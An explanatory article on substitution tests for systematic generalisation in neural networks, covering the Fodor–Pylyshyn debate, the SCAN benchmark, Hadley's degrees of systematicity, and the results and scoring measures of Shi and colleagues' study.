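# Testing systematic generalisation by putting unseen variants into fixed templates

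## Systematic generalisation and the idea of a substitution test

Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts by applying a learned rule for combining them. The standard illustration is an invented verb, "dax". Someone who knows English and learns what "to dax" means will immediately understand "dax twice", without ever having heard the two words together. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) built experiments around this example to test whether neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights to fit examples, can do the same.

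In this example, "[concept] twice" is a template, a fixed sentence with an opening called the slot. Some papers call the template a prompt, even when no chat model is involved. Whatever goes into the slot is the filler. "Jump" and "walk" are primitives, basic concepts that the learner has seen in many settings, in this slot and elsewhere. "Dax" is a variant, a word or phrase that takes a primitive's place. An invented word is a convenient variant, but a synonym or another member of the same category also works. In a substitution test, the tester keeps the template fixed, fills the slot with a variant that the model has not seen in that setting, and checks whether the answer is still right.

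Lake and Baroni write the rule for "twice" as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), where x stands for any command. A learner who has this rule and knows the meaning of "dax" can work out "dax twice" without further training. Another learner might have stored the answers for "jump twice", "walk twice" and "run twice". Both learners give the same answers for those three verbs, so only a verb that the second learner has not stored can distinguish them.

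### The argument of 1988

The question is a good deal older than the networks that researchers now test. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised it as an objection to connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple connected units. With the names that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
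2. So regular a pairing is no accident, and a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is easy if both thoughts consist of the same parts (John, Mary, loving) in different arrangements. A mind that can build one thought then has everything it needs for the other.
4. Nothing about a neural network as such requires it to build its representations from these parts. A network can handle "John loves Mary" and fail on "Mary loves John".
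5. Networks therefore leave the pairing unexplained, unless they implement a system of structured symbols, in which case the symbols do the explaining.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the network picture to learning a language from a phrase book. A traveller can memorise one page without knowing the next, but any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called a mind with such isolated abilities "punctate", and held that no such minds exist.

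They also qualified the claim in two ways that affect test design. First, systematicity is a property of grammar, not vocabulary, so knowing the word "cat" doesn't tell anyone what "deciduous conifer" means. A tester therefore has to supply the meaning of "dax" before a failure on "dax twice" counts against the learner. Second, the argument applies only where a word contributes roughly the same meaning to each sentence it occurs in. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with the idiom "kicked the bucket", so an idiom makes a poor template.

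The connectionist reply addresses what follows from step 4. Even if nothing guarantees that a network will be systematic, training may make it so. Chalmers (1993) demonstrated this in *Connectionism and compositionality*. He used five names and five verbs to make 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts. One network learned to compress each sentence into a pattern of activity over 13 units. A second network then learned, from 75 of the pairs, to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive. It converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, which a table of 75 memorised pairs could not have done, and a network for the reverse direction did equally well.

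Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already argued in 1990 that demonstrations of this kind miss the point. They held that connectionists have to show why systematicity is necessary as a matter of law, not just that some network can have it. Chalmers answered that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that connectionists need to explain why normal development leads to systematicity. Other critics observed that a programmer can also write a symbolic system that is not fully systematic.

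That last point seems to say that symbolic systems have the same problem, which doesn't answer the charge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) give a reasonable response in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They grant that a symbolic system can have gaps, but argue that somebody has to complicate its rules to create them, while a network can have them by default. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list is perhaps the most efficient way to store the language, and a mind that used the list would behave perfectly. But nothing in the list explains why all four sentences should be on it.

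Part of the dispute, then, concerns explanation, which test scores cannot settle, but the rest is empirical. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), a single systematic network is consistent with the 1988 argument, which set no limit on what a network could implement, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict the argument's main criticism. Lake and Baroni announced such a method in 2023. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the resulting model, a small one that translates invented words into rows of coloured discs, struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and made unsystematic errors on many problems inside it. Their finding covers only one model and one training procedure, so other models have to be tested separately.

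### Random splits and deliberate gaps

The ordinary way to test a network is to shuffle the available examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Chalmers did this, and his numbers show the weakness of the method. Each name is the subject of 25 of his 125 active sentences. With 75 sentences drawn at random for training, each name turns up as subject in about 15 of them, and as object in about 15. The second network may never have converted "John loves Michael", but it has converted plenty of sentences with John in first place and plenty with Michael in last. No filler enters a slot for the first time in the test. (The compressing network, moreover, had trained on all 250 sentences, including the ones in the test.)

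A model can therefore score well on a random split either by learning a rule or by stitching together familiar pieces. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) cites many studies in which language-processing models had excellent scores on random splits but failed when the test data differed systematically from the training data.

To prevent the model from reusing stored pieces, the tester removes from the training data every sentence in which a particular word fills a particular slot, keeps sentences with other words in that slot, and tests on the removed sentences. The model then has to treat the word as a member of a class and apply what it has learned about the other members. Robert Hadley proposed a standard of this kind in 1994 under the name "strong systematicity", which requires a network to cope with "Mary loves John" even if "Mary"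 was never the subject of a training sentence. Such a standard was needed because researchers had by then put forward quite a number of networks as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and, as Niklasson and van Gelder complained in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they were answers at all.

If a model fails on the unseen word, this shows that it has not learned a rule that covers that word. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may be relying on the word's similarity to other words without having learned any rule.

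### SCAN

To cut a gap cleanly, the tester needs to know everything that is in the training data. This is the appeal of SCAN, the artificial language that Lake and Baroni made for their experiments. The name marks it as a simplified version of an earlier set of navigation tasks, CommAI. The model reads a command in a small fragment of English and has to write out the matching sequence of actions. Four verbs, "walk", "run", "look" and "jump", each name one action. A fifth, "turn", occurs only with a direction. The remaining words modify or join:

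| Words | Effect | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | turn once, then act | jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| opposite | turn twice, then act | jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| around | turn and act, four times over | jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| twice, thrice | repeat | jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| and | join in the order given | jump and walk | JUMP WALK |
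| after | join in reverse order | jump after walk | WALK JUMP |

Every command has exactly one correct output, and the effects combine without exceptions. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" produces LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The output for "jump around left after jump twice" starts with the second half of the command, JUMP JUMP, followed by LTURN JUMP four times.

The language has 13 input words and 6 actions. Its size follows from the grammar, which Lake and Baroni (2017) printed in full with the preprint of their paper. There are 4 bare verbs. There are 10 directed phrases: each of the four verbs with "left" or "right", plus "turn left" and "turn right". Each directed phrase has a version with "opposite" and a version with "around", which adds 20 more. That makes

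4 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 34 verb phrases.

Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", so there are 34 × 3 = 102 clauses. A command is either a single clause or two clauses with "and" or "after" between them:

102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

The same arithmetic gives the size of a gap in the training data. Seven of the 34 verb phrases contain "jump": the bare verb, and two each of the directed, "opposite" and "around" forms. The other 27 yield 81 clauses and 81 + 2 × 81² = 13,203 commands, which leaves 7,707 commands that contain "jump". A random split that uses 80% of the language for training will include more than 6,000 of these. In their version of the "dax" test, Lake and Baroni trained on only one of them, the bare command "jump", and tested on the rest. The training data still included "twice", "around left" and every other modifier applied to "walk", "run" and "look". The same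 network design scored 99.7% on the random split and 0.08% on the withheld "jump" commands.

SCAN has critics, including Baroni, one of its creators. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was meant to test, and that models that do well on it do not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. SCAN is still the clearest example of a substitution test, because anyone can list every command and check which ones were in a model's training data.

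### Longer inputs, new structures and rewording

Researchers also test models on inputs longer than any in training, on new phrase structures, and on new wordings of a whole task. All of these can be called generalisation, but a model may do well on one and badly on another. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Compositionality Decomposed*, using an artificial language of string operations such as "reverse" and "repeat". They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and it got 92% of ordinary test items right. They also tested it on four pairs of operations that they had kept out of training, a design similar to a substitution test. Accuracy was 72% on those pairs and 50% on inputs with more operations than any in training.

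A test of longer inputs doesn't have to put any word in an unfamiliar slot. Lake and Baroni trained networks on every SCAN command that takes up to 22 actions and tested them on the commands that take 24 to 48. A model that knows every word and rule in such a command may still stop too early, and telling the networks the correct length in advance removed part of the difficulty. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn drew the corresponding distinction between systematicity and productivity, the capacity to deal with indefinitely many sentences. They separated the two because an opponent could deny that human abilities are unbounded but would still have to explain why people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John".

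New phrase structures are easier to confuse with substitution, since the same words may occur in both tests. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, rewrote the core of SCAN as 12 templates, some with a slot for the verb. If the training data include "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", but never "jump around right", then testing the model on "jump around right" is a substitution test, because the template is familiar and the filler is new to it. If the data instead contain no verb at all in "[verb] around right", only "[verb] around left" and "[verb] right", the model has to assemble the template from what it knows of "around" and "right". A network of the same design scored 98% on the first test and 2% on the second, so passing a substitution test is no evidence that a network can assemble new structures.

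Rewording a whole prompt changes too much at once for the present purpose. It alters the vocabulary, word order, length and perhaps the layout, and any of these may be responsible if the answer changes. Rewording is still useful for testing how robust a model is to differences in phrasing. A substitution test changes only the filler of one slot, so a wrong answer after a right one points to that filler in that template. The two tests are most alike when the new filler is a synonym, because the correct answer then stays the same, as it does with a faithful rewording, but the synonym swap still leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

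## How a substitution test is built

To build a substitution test, the tester picks primitives, replaces them with slots where they occur, lists variants to fill the slots, and decides what the model will see of those variants in training. The tester then fills the slots, works out the correct answers, removes any test items that also appear in the training set, trains the model and scores it. Each step is simple, but a careless choice at any of them can make the test much easier or harder than it looks.

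Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) spelled out nearly all of these choices in *Revisit Systematic Generalization via Meaningful Learning*, which makes it a good worked example. They wanted to explain why, in Lake and Baroni's results, the network design that failed on the withheld "jump" commands did very well in the same test with "turn left". They suspected that links in meaning were responsible, since "turn left and walk" calls for exactly the same actions as the familiar "walk left".

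The first version of the study, *Synonymous Generalization in Sequence-to-Sequence Recurrent Networks* (Shi, 2020), tested a single type of network, mainly on commands to a robot. Later versions have different experiments, and the version published in 2022 has the same main scores as the revision before it.

### Primitives, slots and variants

A good primitive occurs in many training sentences, because each of those sentences can become a template. For SCAN, Shi and colleagues chose the verbs "jump", "look", "run" and "walk" as primitives. They also wanted less artificial material, so they adapted two collections of questions paired with queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Geography has 880 questions about the United States, and Advising has 4,570 about university courses. They picked four primitives at random for each of the adapted versions, GEO and ADV.

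Next comes the slot. The revision that preceded the final version of Shi's paper defines one function that cuts the primitive out of a sentence, so that "jump twice" becomes "[concept] twice", and another that fills the gap, so that "[concept] twice" becomes "jump_0 twice". The final version has these templates (the spelling "rivier" is in the original):

| Data | Template | Primitive | Example variant | Output symbol for both |
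|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | [concept] twice | jump | jump_0 | JUMP |
| GEO | how many people in [concept] | new york city | houston city | CITY_NAME |
| GEO | how long is [concept] | mississippi rivier | red rivier | RIVER_NAME |
| GEO | where is [concept] | dc | kansas | STATE_NAME |
| GEO | what states capital is [concept] | dover | salem | CAPITAL_NAME |
| ADV | who teaches [concept] ? | a history of american film | advanced ai techniques | TOPIC |
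| ADV | does [concept] give upper-level courses ? | aaron magid | cargo | INSTRUCTOR |
| ADV | name core courses for [concept] . | aaptis | survmeth | DEPARTMENT |
| ADV | can undergrads take [concept] ? | 100 | 171 | NUMBER |

Cutting and filling a slot by machine works only if the rest of the sentence doesn't depend on the filler. Even in English, the article depends on the word that follows, so CheckList, a testing tool that Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*, chooses between "a lawyer" and "an engineer" automatically. But *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) notes that the tool cannot keep several parts of a template in agreement, as languages with richer word endings require. A model that fails on a sentence with broken agreement may be failing because of the grammar rather than the variant. The slot also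 has to accept the right kind of word. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes SCAN as a set of templates in which each slot accepts only action words or only direction words.

Shi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of variant of a primitive: another form of the same expression (as "U.S." is of "United States"), a synonym, and another member of the same category. For SCAN they made new forms by adding a number to the verb, such as "jump_0" and "jump_1". For the databases they used other members of the same category, such as another city or instructor.

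Many language models split words into pieces, and a model that reads "jump_0" as "jump" followed by "_0" can get most of the answer from the first piece. Shi and colleagues avoided this by splitting only at spaces, so that "jump_0" is a single token, the unit of text that a model processes, and starts out with no connection to "jump". This works less well for the databases. "Houston city" consists of two tokens, and the second is also the last token of "new york city".

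### What the model sees of a variant

The study exposes the network to the variants in one of two ways. In the first, which Shi and colleagues call inductive learning, the training data include one example of each variant in context, such as "jump_0 twice" with the output JUMP JUMP. In the second, which they call deductive learning, the data instead include a dictionary rule without context, such as "jump_0" with the output JUMP, or "houston city" with the output CITY_NAME. The terms come from two ways of teaching grammar. In both cases, the network also trains on the original data, which contain the primitive in many sentences.

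"One example" means one distinct example, which a network may see many times. The networks went through their training data up to 320 or 640 times, depending on the type, and saw the example on every pass. Lake and Baroni also repeated the bare command "jump" so that it made up about a tenth of everything their networks saw, because scores were worse without the repetition. Two studies that both report one training example per variant can therefore differ greatly in how often their networks saw it.

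Shi and colleagues did not test variants without any exposure, because a network cannot have learned anything about a word that never occurs in training. Such a test is still worth running, because it shows how many commands the network can get right by guessing. In the 2020 version, Shi gave each of four colours in the robot commands two new names, for example "pink" and "orange" for red. The network got 48.6% of the test commands right before any exposure to the new names, and 96.4% once it had a dictionary rule for each. With only four colours to choose from, some guesses were bound to be right, so the effect of the rules is better measured from 48.6% than from zero.

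### Filling, answers and overlap

The templates in the table above are used only for exposure. For the test, Shi and colleagues turned every training sentence containing a primitive into a template and inserted the variants. A network exposed to "jump_0 twice" might then be tested on "jump_0 around left and walk thrice". On SCAN this produced 308,240 test commands, all the filled commands except the 40 used for exposure.

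The right answers are easy to obtain because the tester assumes that each filled sentence has the same answer as the original. The method is sound only if that assumption holds, and in natural language it sometimes doesn't. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of reported beliefs. Peter may believe one of two sentences with the same meaning but not the other, so a tester who swaps synonyms inside "Peter thinks that ..." can mark correct answers as wrong.

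A test should exclude the exposure examples to avoid overlap with the training data. Its designers must also decide how much information about the primitive in the same context to leave in the training data. If "jump twice" appears there alongside "jump_0 twice", the network can compare the two directly. Shi and colleagues therefore added harder settings to their standard one. In the "difficult" setting, they removed "jump twice" and its counterparts from the training data. In the "challenging" setting, they also removed sentences with the primitive that were as long as the exposure example, such as "jump left". With dictionary rules, the difficult setting leaves out the rules for the primitives and keeps those for the variants.

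On SCAN, these settings are less demanding than their names suggest. The difficult setting removes 4 of the 20,946 commands in the standard training set, and the challenging setting removes 18. Thousands of commands with "jump" remain in both.

### Training

Shi and colleagues trained three types of network: a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word; a convolutional network, which works on short stretches of neighbouring words; and a small transformer. They trained all of them from scratch, because a network already trained on English text might have learned that Houston is a city. They ran each experiment five times and reported the average.

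The average matters because one lucky run can mislead. On SCAN's withheld "jump" commands, Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, found that most of the specialised methods they tried reached 99% with at least one seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Reporting only the best runs would have made those methods look about equally good. Choosing a network design after seeing the test results can mislead in a similar way. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs, and the one that did best across their experiments scored 0.08% on "jump", while the one that did best on this particular test scored 1.2%. The difference is harmless here because both designs failed, but it won't be harmless in every test.

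### Three ways to score

The usual measure for these tests is sequence accuracy. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, state that an output counts as correct only if it matches the reference perfectly. Token accuracy gives credit for each correct symbol. Consistency compares the output for the variant with the output for the primitive, whether or not either is correct.

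Suppose that two networks receive the command "jump left twice", for which the right output is LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP, and then the same command with three variants of "jump":

| Command or measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| jump left twice | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP | LTURN LTURN JUMP JUMP |
| jump_0 left twice | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP | LTURN LTURN JUMP JUMP |
| jump_1 left twice | LTURN JUMP LTURN WALK | LTURN LTURN JUMP JUMP |
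| jump_2 left twice | LTURN JUMP LTURN RUN | LTURN LTURN JUMP JUMP |
| Token accuracy on the variants | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Sequence accuracy on the variants | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Consistency with "jump" | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Network B applies "twice" incorrectly, doubling each action separately instead of repeating the pair. But it treats all three variants exactly as it treats "jump", which is what the substitution was meant to test. Network A applies "twice" correctly but handles two of the variants unreliably. Either accuracy measure alone would rank A above B without showing why.

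Token accuracy is the least strict of the three measures, and it can be badly misleading on database queries. The query for "how many people in new york city" has 18 tokens, and only six of them name the category, as CITY or CITY_NAME. If Houston were put into the same template and a network treated it as a state, the network would write the state query but still get the other 12 tokens right. Its token accuracy would be 67%, even though it had put the variant in entirely the wrong category.

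Consistency has its own weakness, because it can depend on how the synonym appears in training. Hupkes and colleagues tested this by giving each of four operations in their language of string operations a synonym. When synonym and original were equally common in training, a transformer gave the same output for both in 98% of cases, a convolutional network in 95% and a recurrent one in 80%. In a second test, the synonym appeared in only about 0.1% of the training data, always in commands with no other operation. Consistency fell to 90%, 58% and 60% respectively.

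The transformer could have reached 90% agreement without recognising the synonyms, because two outputs also agree if the network has learned each word separately and gets both right. Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence, because learning the two words separately and correctly can't produce it. When at least one output in a pair was wrong, the two agreed in only 34% of cases for the transformer, 14% for the recurrent network and 9% for the convolutional network. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that none of the three treated the words as true synonyms.

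### The results of the worked example

These are the sequence accuracies that Shi and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Data | Network | Example in context: standard | Difficult | Challenging | Dictionary rule: standard | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Recurrent | 99.95 | 99.85 | 99.80 | 98.27 | 95.39 |
| SCAN | Convolutional | 99.85 | 99.52 | 97.57 | 99.96 | 96.66 |
| SCAN | Transformer | 97.35 | 96.86 | 96.38 | 91.94 | 91.26 |
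| GEO | Recurrent | 44.95 | 43.27 | 36.77 | 13.61 | 7.76 |
| GEO | Convolutional | 69.46 | 51.20 | 48.58 | 4.85 | 4.04 |
| GEO | Transformer | 45.93 | 44.59 | 36.93 | 36.38 | 31.57 |
| ADV | Recurrent | 36.18 | 35.69 | 35.45 | 12.84 | 12.66 |
| ADV | Convolutional | 45.08 | 42.14 | 41.37 | 32.33 | 23.58 |
| ADV | Transformer | 42.59 | 41.28 | 38.88 | 47.43 | 43.24 |

With one example in context, every network stays above 96% on SCAN, even in the challenging setting. More exposure would have helped little. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues started with a training set of 235,002 commands that covered the variants thoroughly, then reduced the number of examples per variant step by step. The recurrent network still scored 99.92% with a single example per variant.

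On the two databases the standard scores lie between 36% and 69%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater complexity of real questions and queries. That is surely part of the cause, but the networks also had not fully mastered the familiar questions, which accounts for some of the loss. The convolutional network scored 77% on the GEO training data and 69% on the variants, a fairly small loss of 8 points. The transformer fell from 92% to 46%, losing about half its accuracy. On ADV all three networks lost 40 points or more. Without the training scores, the recurrent network and the transformer would look equally good on GEO, although the transformer scored higher in training and lost more on the variants.

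The convolutional network got 88% of GEO tokens right and 69% of whole queries. The 12% of tokens it got wrong are all in the 31% of queries it got wrong, so if the queries are of similar length, roughly two in five tokens in those queries are wrong. When the network failed, it usually wrote a substantially different query rather than making an isolated slip.

The harder settings make almost no difference on SCAN, as expected given how little they remove. On GEO, the convolutional network lost 18 points when 4 of the 724 training examples were removed. The other two networks lost less than two points in the same setting, well within the variation between their runs. Shi and colleagues take the losses as evidence that prior knowledge of the primitive matters. The convolutional result supports this, but it doesn't explain why so few examples matter so much to one type of network and not to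 the others.

Dictionary rules worked less well in most cases and nearly failed on GEO, where the convolutional network dropped from 69% to 5%. (The published text presents this network's fall from 32.33% to 23.58% between the two dictionary settings as a GEO result, but according to the tables those figures are for ADV, and the GEO figures are 4.85% and 4.04%.) Exceptions include the transformer on ADV, which did better with rules than with examples. Shi and colleagues conclude that networks are better at finding patterns in specific examples than at applying general rules.

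The rule may have failed on GEO because its format was unfamiliar rather than because it was a rule, and the design does not exclude this simpler explanation. On SCAN, "jump" with the output JUMP is an ordinary command, so a rule for "jump_0" looks like the rest of the data. On GEO, no question is just a city name, and no query is just the symbol CITY_NAME.

Shi and colleagues also varied the numbers of primitives and variants for the recurrent network on SCAN, again with dictionary rules. Scores rose and became steadier as the number of primitives increased from one to four, and stayed high with up to 20 variants per primitive. The improvement from adding primitives surprised them, since a rule for "look" contains no information about "jump". They suggest that having several rules helps the network separate the verbs from their context, and so learn "[concept] right" as a distinct pattern.

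### Unchanged answers and changed answers

In every item of this study, the correct output is the same for the variant as for the primitive. "Jump_0" still means JUMP, and every city becomes CITY_NAME. The study is therefore an unchanged-answer test. In a changed-answer test, the output has to change in the matching place. If "look" replaces "jump" in "jump left twice", the correct output changes from LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP to LTURN LOOK LTURN LOOK.

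Write f(x) for the model's output on the sentence x, and s(x) for the sentence after the swap. An unchanged-answer test checks whether

f(s(x)) = f(x).

A changed-answer test checks whether

f(s(x)) = t(f(x)),

where t makes the corresponding swap in the output, here LOOK for JUMP. Mathematicians call the first property invariance and the second equivariance. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) presents a network whose design makes it equivariant to swaps between words of the same class, so that it does not have to learn the property from data.

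Software testers have long used checks of this form, known as metamorphic testing, and Ribeiro and colleagues adapted them for language models. Their invariance tests expect the same prediction after a change to the input, and their directional expectation tests expect a particular difference. Both need only the relation between two outputs, as Racharak and colleagues (2025) stress in *Test It Before You Trust It*, so a tester can run them on sentences that nobody has labelled with the right answer. The drawback is that Network B in the example above would pass with full marks. For a changed-answer test, the tester can measure consistency in the same way after undoing the swap by turning each LOOK in the second output back into JUMP.

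Whether a substitution changes the expected query can depend on the data's format. In the original Geography data, the query for "how many people live in new york" ends by comparing the state's name with "new york", so replacing "new york" with "ohio" in the question requires the same change in the query. GEO has a placeholder at that point, so the same swap leaves the query unchanged.

The two kinds make very different demands. For an unchanged answer, the network only has to treat "jump_0" as equivalent to "jump", since it has already produced JUMP in every position where the test requires it. On GEO it might get away with even less. A question that begins "how long is" probably concerns a river whatever the next word is, so a network could sometimes write the right query without taking any notice of the variant. (On SCAN it has to take notice, because "jump_0" and "walk_0" require different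 outputs.)

When Lake and Baroni withheld "jump", the symbol JUMP occurred in training only as the complete output of the bare command. In the test, the network had to write it after a turn, several times in a row, and before and after other actions. Later recurrent networks did only somewhat better than the original 0.08%. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports an average of 12.5%, and the baseline of Li and colleagues reached 14.0%. The same baseline scored 92.0% on "turn left", where Lake and Baroni had found 90%. They suspected that the network did well on this command because it had plenty of practice in using the output symbol LTURN, which also occurs in the outputs for "walk left", "run left" and many other training commands.

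Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*. They took the withheld "jump" commands and replaced JUMP with WALK in all training and test outputs. Training still included "jump" only by itself, but a transformer now got almost everything right. Since the input commands were unchanged, the unfamiliar output symbol must have been the main obstacle.

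A measurement by Lake and Baroni suggests how the obstacle arises. They compared their network's internal patterns for different commands, on a scale where 1 means two patterns point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, but the training command closest to "jump" scored only 0.15 against it. Nothing in the training data had encouraged the network to treat "jump" like the other verbs. Training does encourage this when "jump" shares an output with another word, as it shares JUMP with "jump_0".

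Patel and colleagues rightly argue that the setup with "jump_0" therefore doesn't count as generalisation to a new primitive from one example. Shi and colleagues presented their findings as evidence against the view that neural networks are bad at systematic generalisation, but they demonstrated only that a network can transfer what it knows about a word to a new name for it, and that one example can be enough. That largely explains the success with "turn left", but the failure with "jump" remains. When Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training data, their network reached 38.3% with 8 of them and 88.4% with 32. The recurrent network of Shi and colleagues scored 99.95% after one command with "jump_0". This difference doesn't show progress between 2018 and 2022, because the second network never had to place a new symbol in its output.

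## What counts as unseen

Before the test, the recurrent network of Shi and colleagues had met "jump_0" in a single command, such as "jump_0 twice". Lake and Baroni's network had met "jump" many times, but always by itself. Testers can call both words unseen, since neither had occurred in the commands used for scoring. The label covers quite different situations, though, and a score means little until one knows which of them the training data created:

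| What the training data contained | Example from training | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| The word nowhere | none | dax twice |
| The word only by itself | jump | jump twice |
| The word in other templates but not in this one | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
| The word in every position, but not with this neighbour | John loves Jim, Jim loves Mary | John loves Mary |
| The template with no filler at all | jump around left, jump right | jump around right |

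The tested word becomes more familiar from "dax" down to "John". In the last row, the template is new. No verb has ever filled "[verb] around right", though "jump" itself may be as familiar as any word in the language.

### Hadley's degrees of systematicity

Hadley's strong systematicity is the highest of three degrees, which cover the middle of this range. They are best known from his 1994 article, but an earlier version is in a conference paper. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, ranked networks by how new a sentence they can handle:

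- **Weak systematicity**: the network handles new sentences if every word in them has already occurred in every position that the grammar allows it.
- **Quasi-systematicity**: the network also handles sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if "Tom" has already been the object of a simple sentence such as "Jane saw Tom".
- **Strong systematicity**: the network handles a word in a position where it never occurred in training.

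*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) uses substitution to illustrate the difference between weak and strong systematicity. A weakly systematic model can replace the subject "Mary" with "the Martian sous-chef" only if it has seen that phrase as a subject before, whereas a strongly systematic model can put the phrase anywhere the grammar permits.

Hadley used the distinction to re-examine results that others had offered as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn. St. John and McClelland had trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences that can be made from 10 nouns and 10 verbs, with each verb in the active or the passive. The network assigned the right meaning to 97% of the other 250. Almost certainly, no noun in those 250 sentences was new to its position. Each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so it would be missing from a position in training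 only if all 200 landed among the 250 test sentences, which practically never happens in a random draw. The 97% was therefore evidence only of weak systematicity.

Hadley argued that people do better than that. A child at the zoo who learns the word "otter" from "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

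Later versions of the strong degree are more demanding. A 1993 version also requires the network to handle the word inside embedded sentences. According to *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025), a significant fraction of the possible pairings of words and positions must also be missing from the training data. The paper's own experiments had to relax this requirement because their grammar allows each word in only a few positions.

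Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, applied Hadley's scheme to current benchmarks and found that many test less than strong systematicity. They think SCAN's random split probably tests only weak systematicity, while its "jump" split aims at strong systematicity. They also say that the test in which Hupkes and colleagues withheld four pairs of operations is a test of weak systematicity. The transformer scored 72% on those pairs, which suggests that even weak systematicity doesn't come automatically.

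### Words that never occur in training

A word that never occurs in training is usually no test of systematic generalisation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them when the word occurs. If "dax" never occurs, its numbers stay random, and nothing marks it as a verb like "jump" rather than a modifier like "twice". A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the network has a rule for verbs. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, compared such a test to expecting someone who doesn't know whether "zork" is a noun or a verb to use it properly.

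Something has to link the new word to its class. This can be its spelling, if the model reads words in pieces, or a definition or example in context. Niklasson and van Gelder supplied the class directly. Their network had to convert logical formulas of the form "if p then q" into "not p, or q", and back again. With the four symbols p, q, r and s there are 288 such inferences, and the network trained on the 126 that do not contain s. A separate network, which had learned to encode symbols together with their classes, then received a new pattern for s with the label "proposition" and produced an embedding for it without further training. With this embedding, the first network got all 162 inferences containing s right in each of five runs.

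Niklasson and van Gelder ranked this above Hadley's strong systematicity because a wholly new symbol should be harder to handle than a known symbol in a new place. That ranking seems generous, because the label already gave the network the new symbol's class, and the task requires nothing more about the symbol. Whatever s stands for, "if s then q" becomes "not s, or q". In SCAN, a network given a label marking "dax" as a verb would still have no way to determine which action to output.

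### "Turn left" and "jump"

Lake and Baroni avoided this problem by giving the network the meaning of the tested command. Their scores of 90.0% on "turn left" and 0.08% on "jump" come from splits with the same design, but the two commands are not equally novel. Both words in "turn left" occur throughout the training data, in commands such as "turn right twice" and "walk left twice", so "turn left twice" is a new combination of familiar words. The word "jump" occurs in the training data only by itself.

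This difference seems to matter less than the unfamiliar output symbol, though. When Patel and colleagues replaced JUMP with WALK, their transformer had hardly any trouble with "jump", even though the word had still occurred only by itself.

The 90% for "turn left" is an average of five runs with quite different scores. Lake and Baroni examined the run with the median score, which made 45 errors. By the same count that gives 7,706 test commands for "jump", there are 1,208 for "turn left", so this run got about 96% right and the two weakest must have averaged around 80%. All 45 errors were on commands with "and" or "after" in which one half was just "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could do "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands the first command making this mistake.

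In the median run on "jump", the network got only two commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with "jump" on its own, so the network could output the one answer it had learned for that word and then continue with familiar material.

Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training data to give the network some evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The published version of the paper has results for the network that had done best on "jump", and Lake and Baroni's preprint has them for the network that was best overall:

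| Longer "jump" commands in training | Best network on "jump" | Best network overall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | not reported | 4.1% |
| 8 | 38.3% | 15.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 70.2% |
| 32 | 88.4% | 89.9% |

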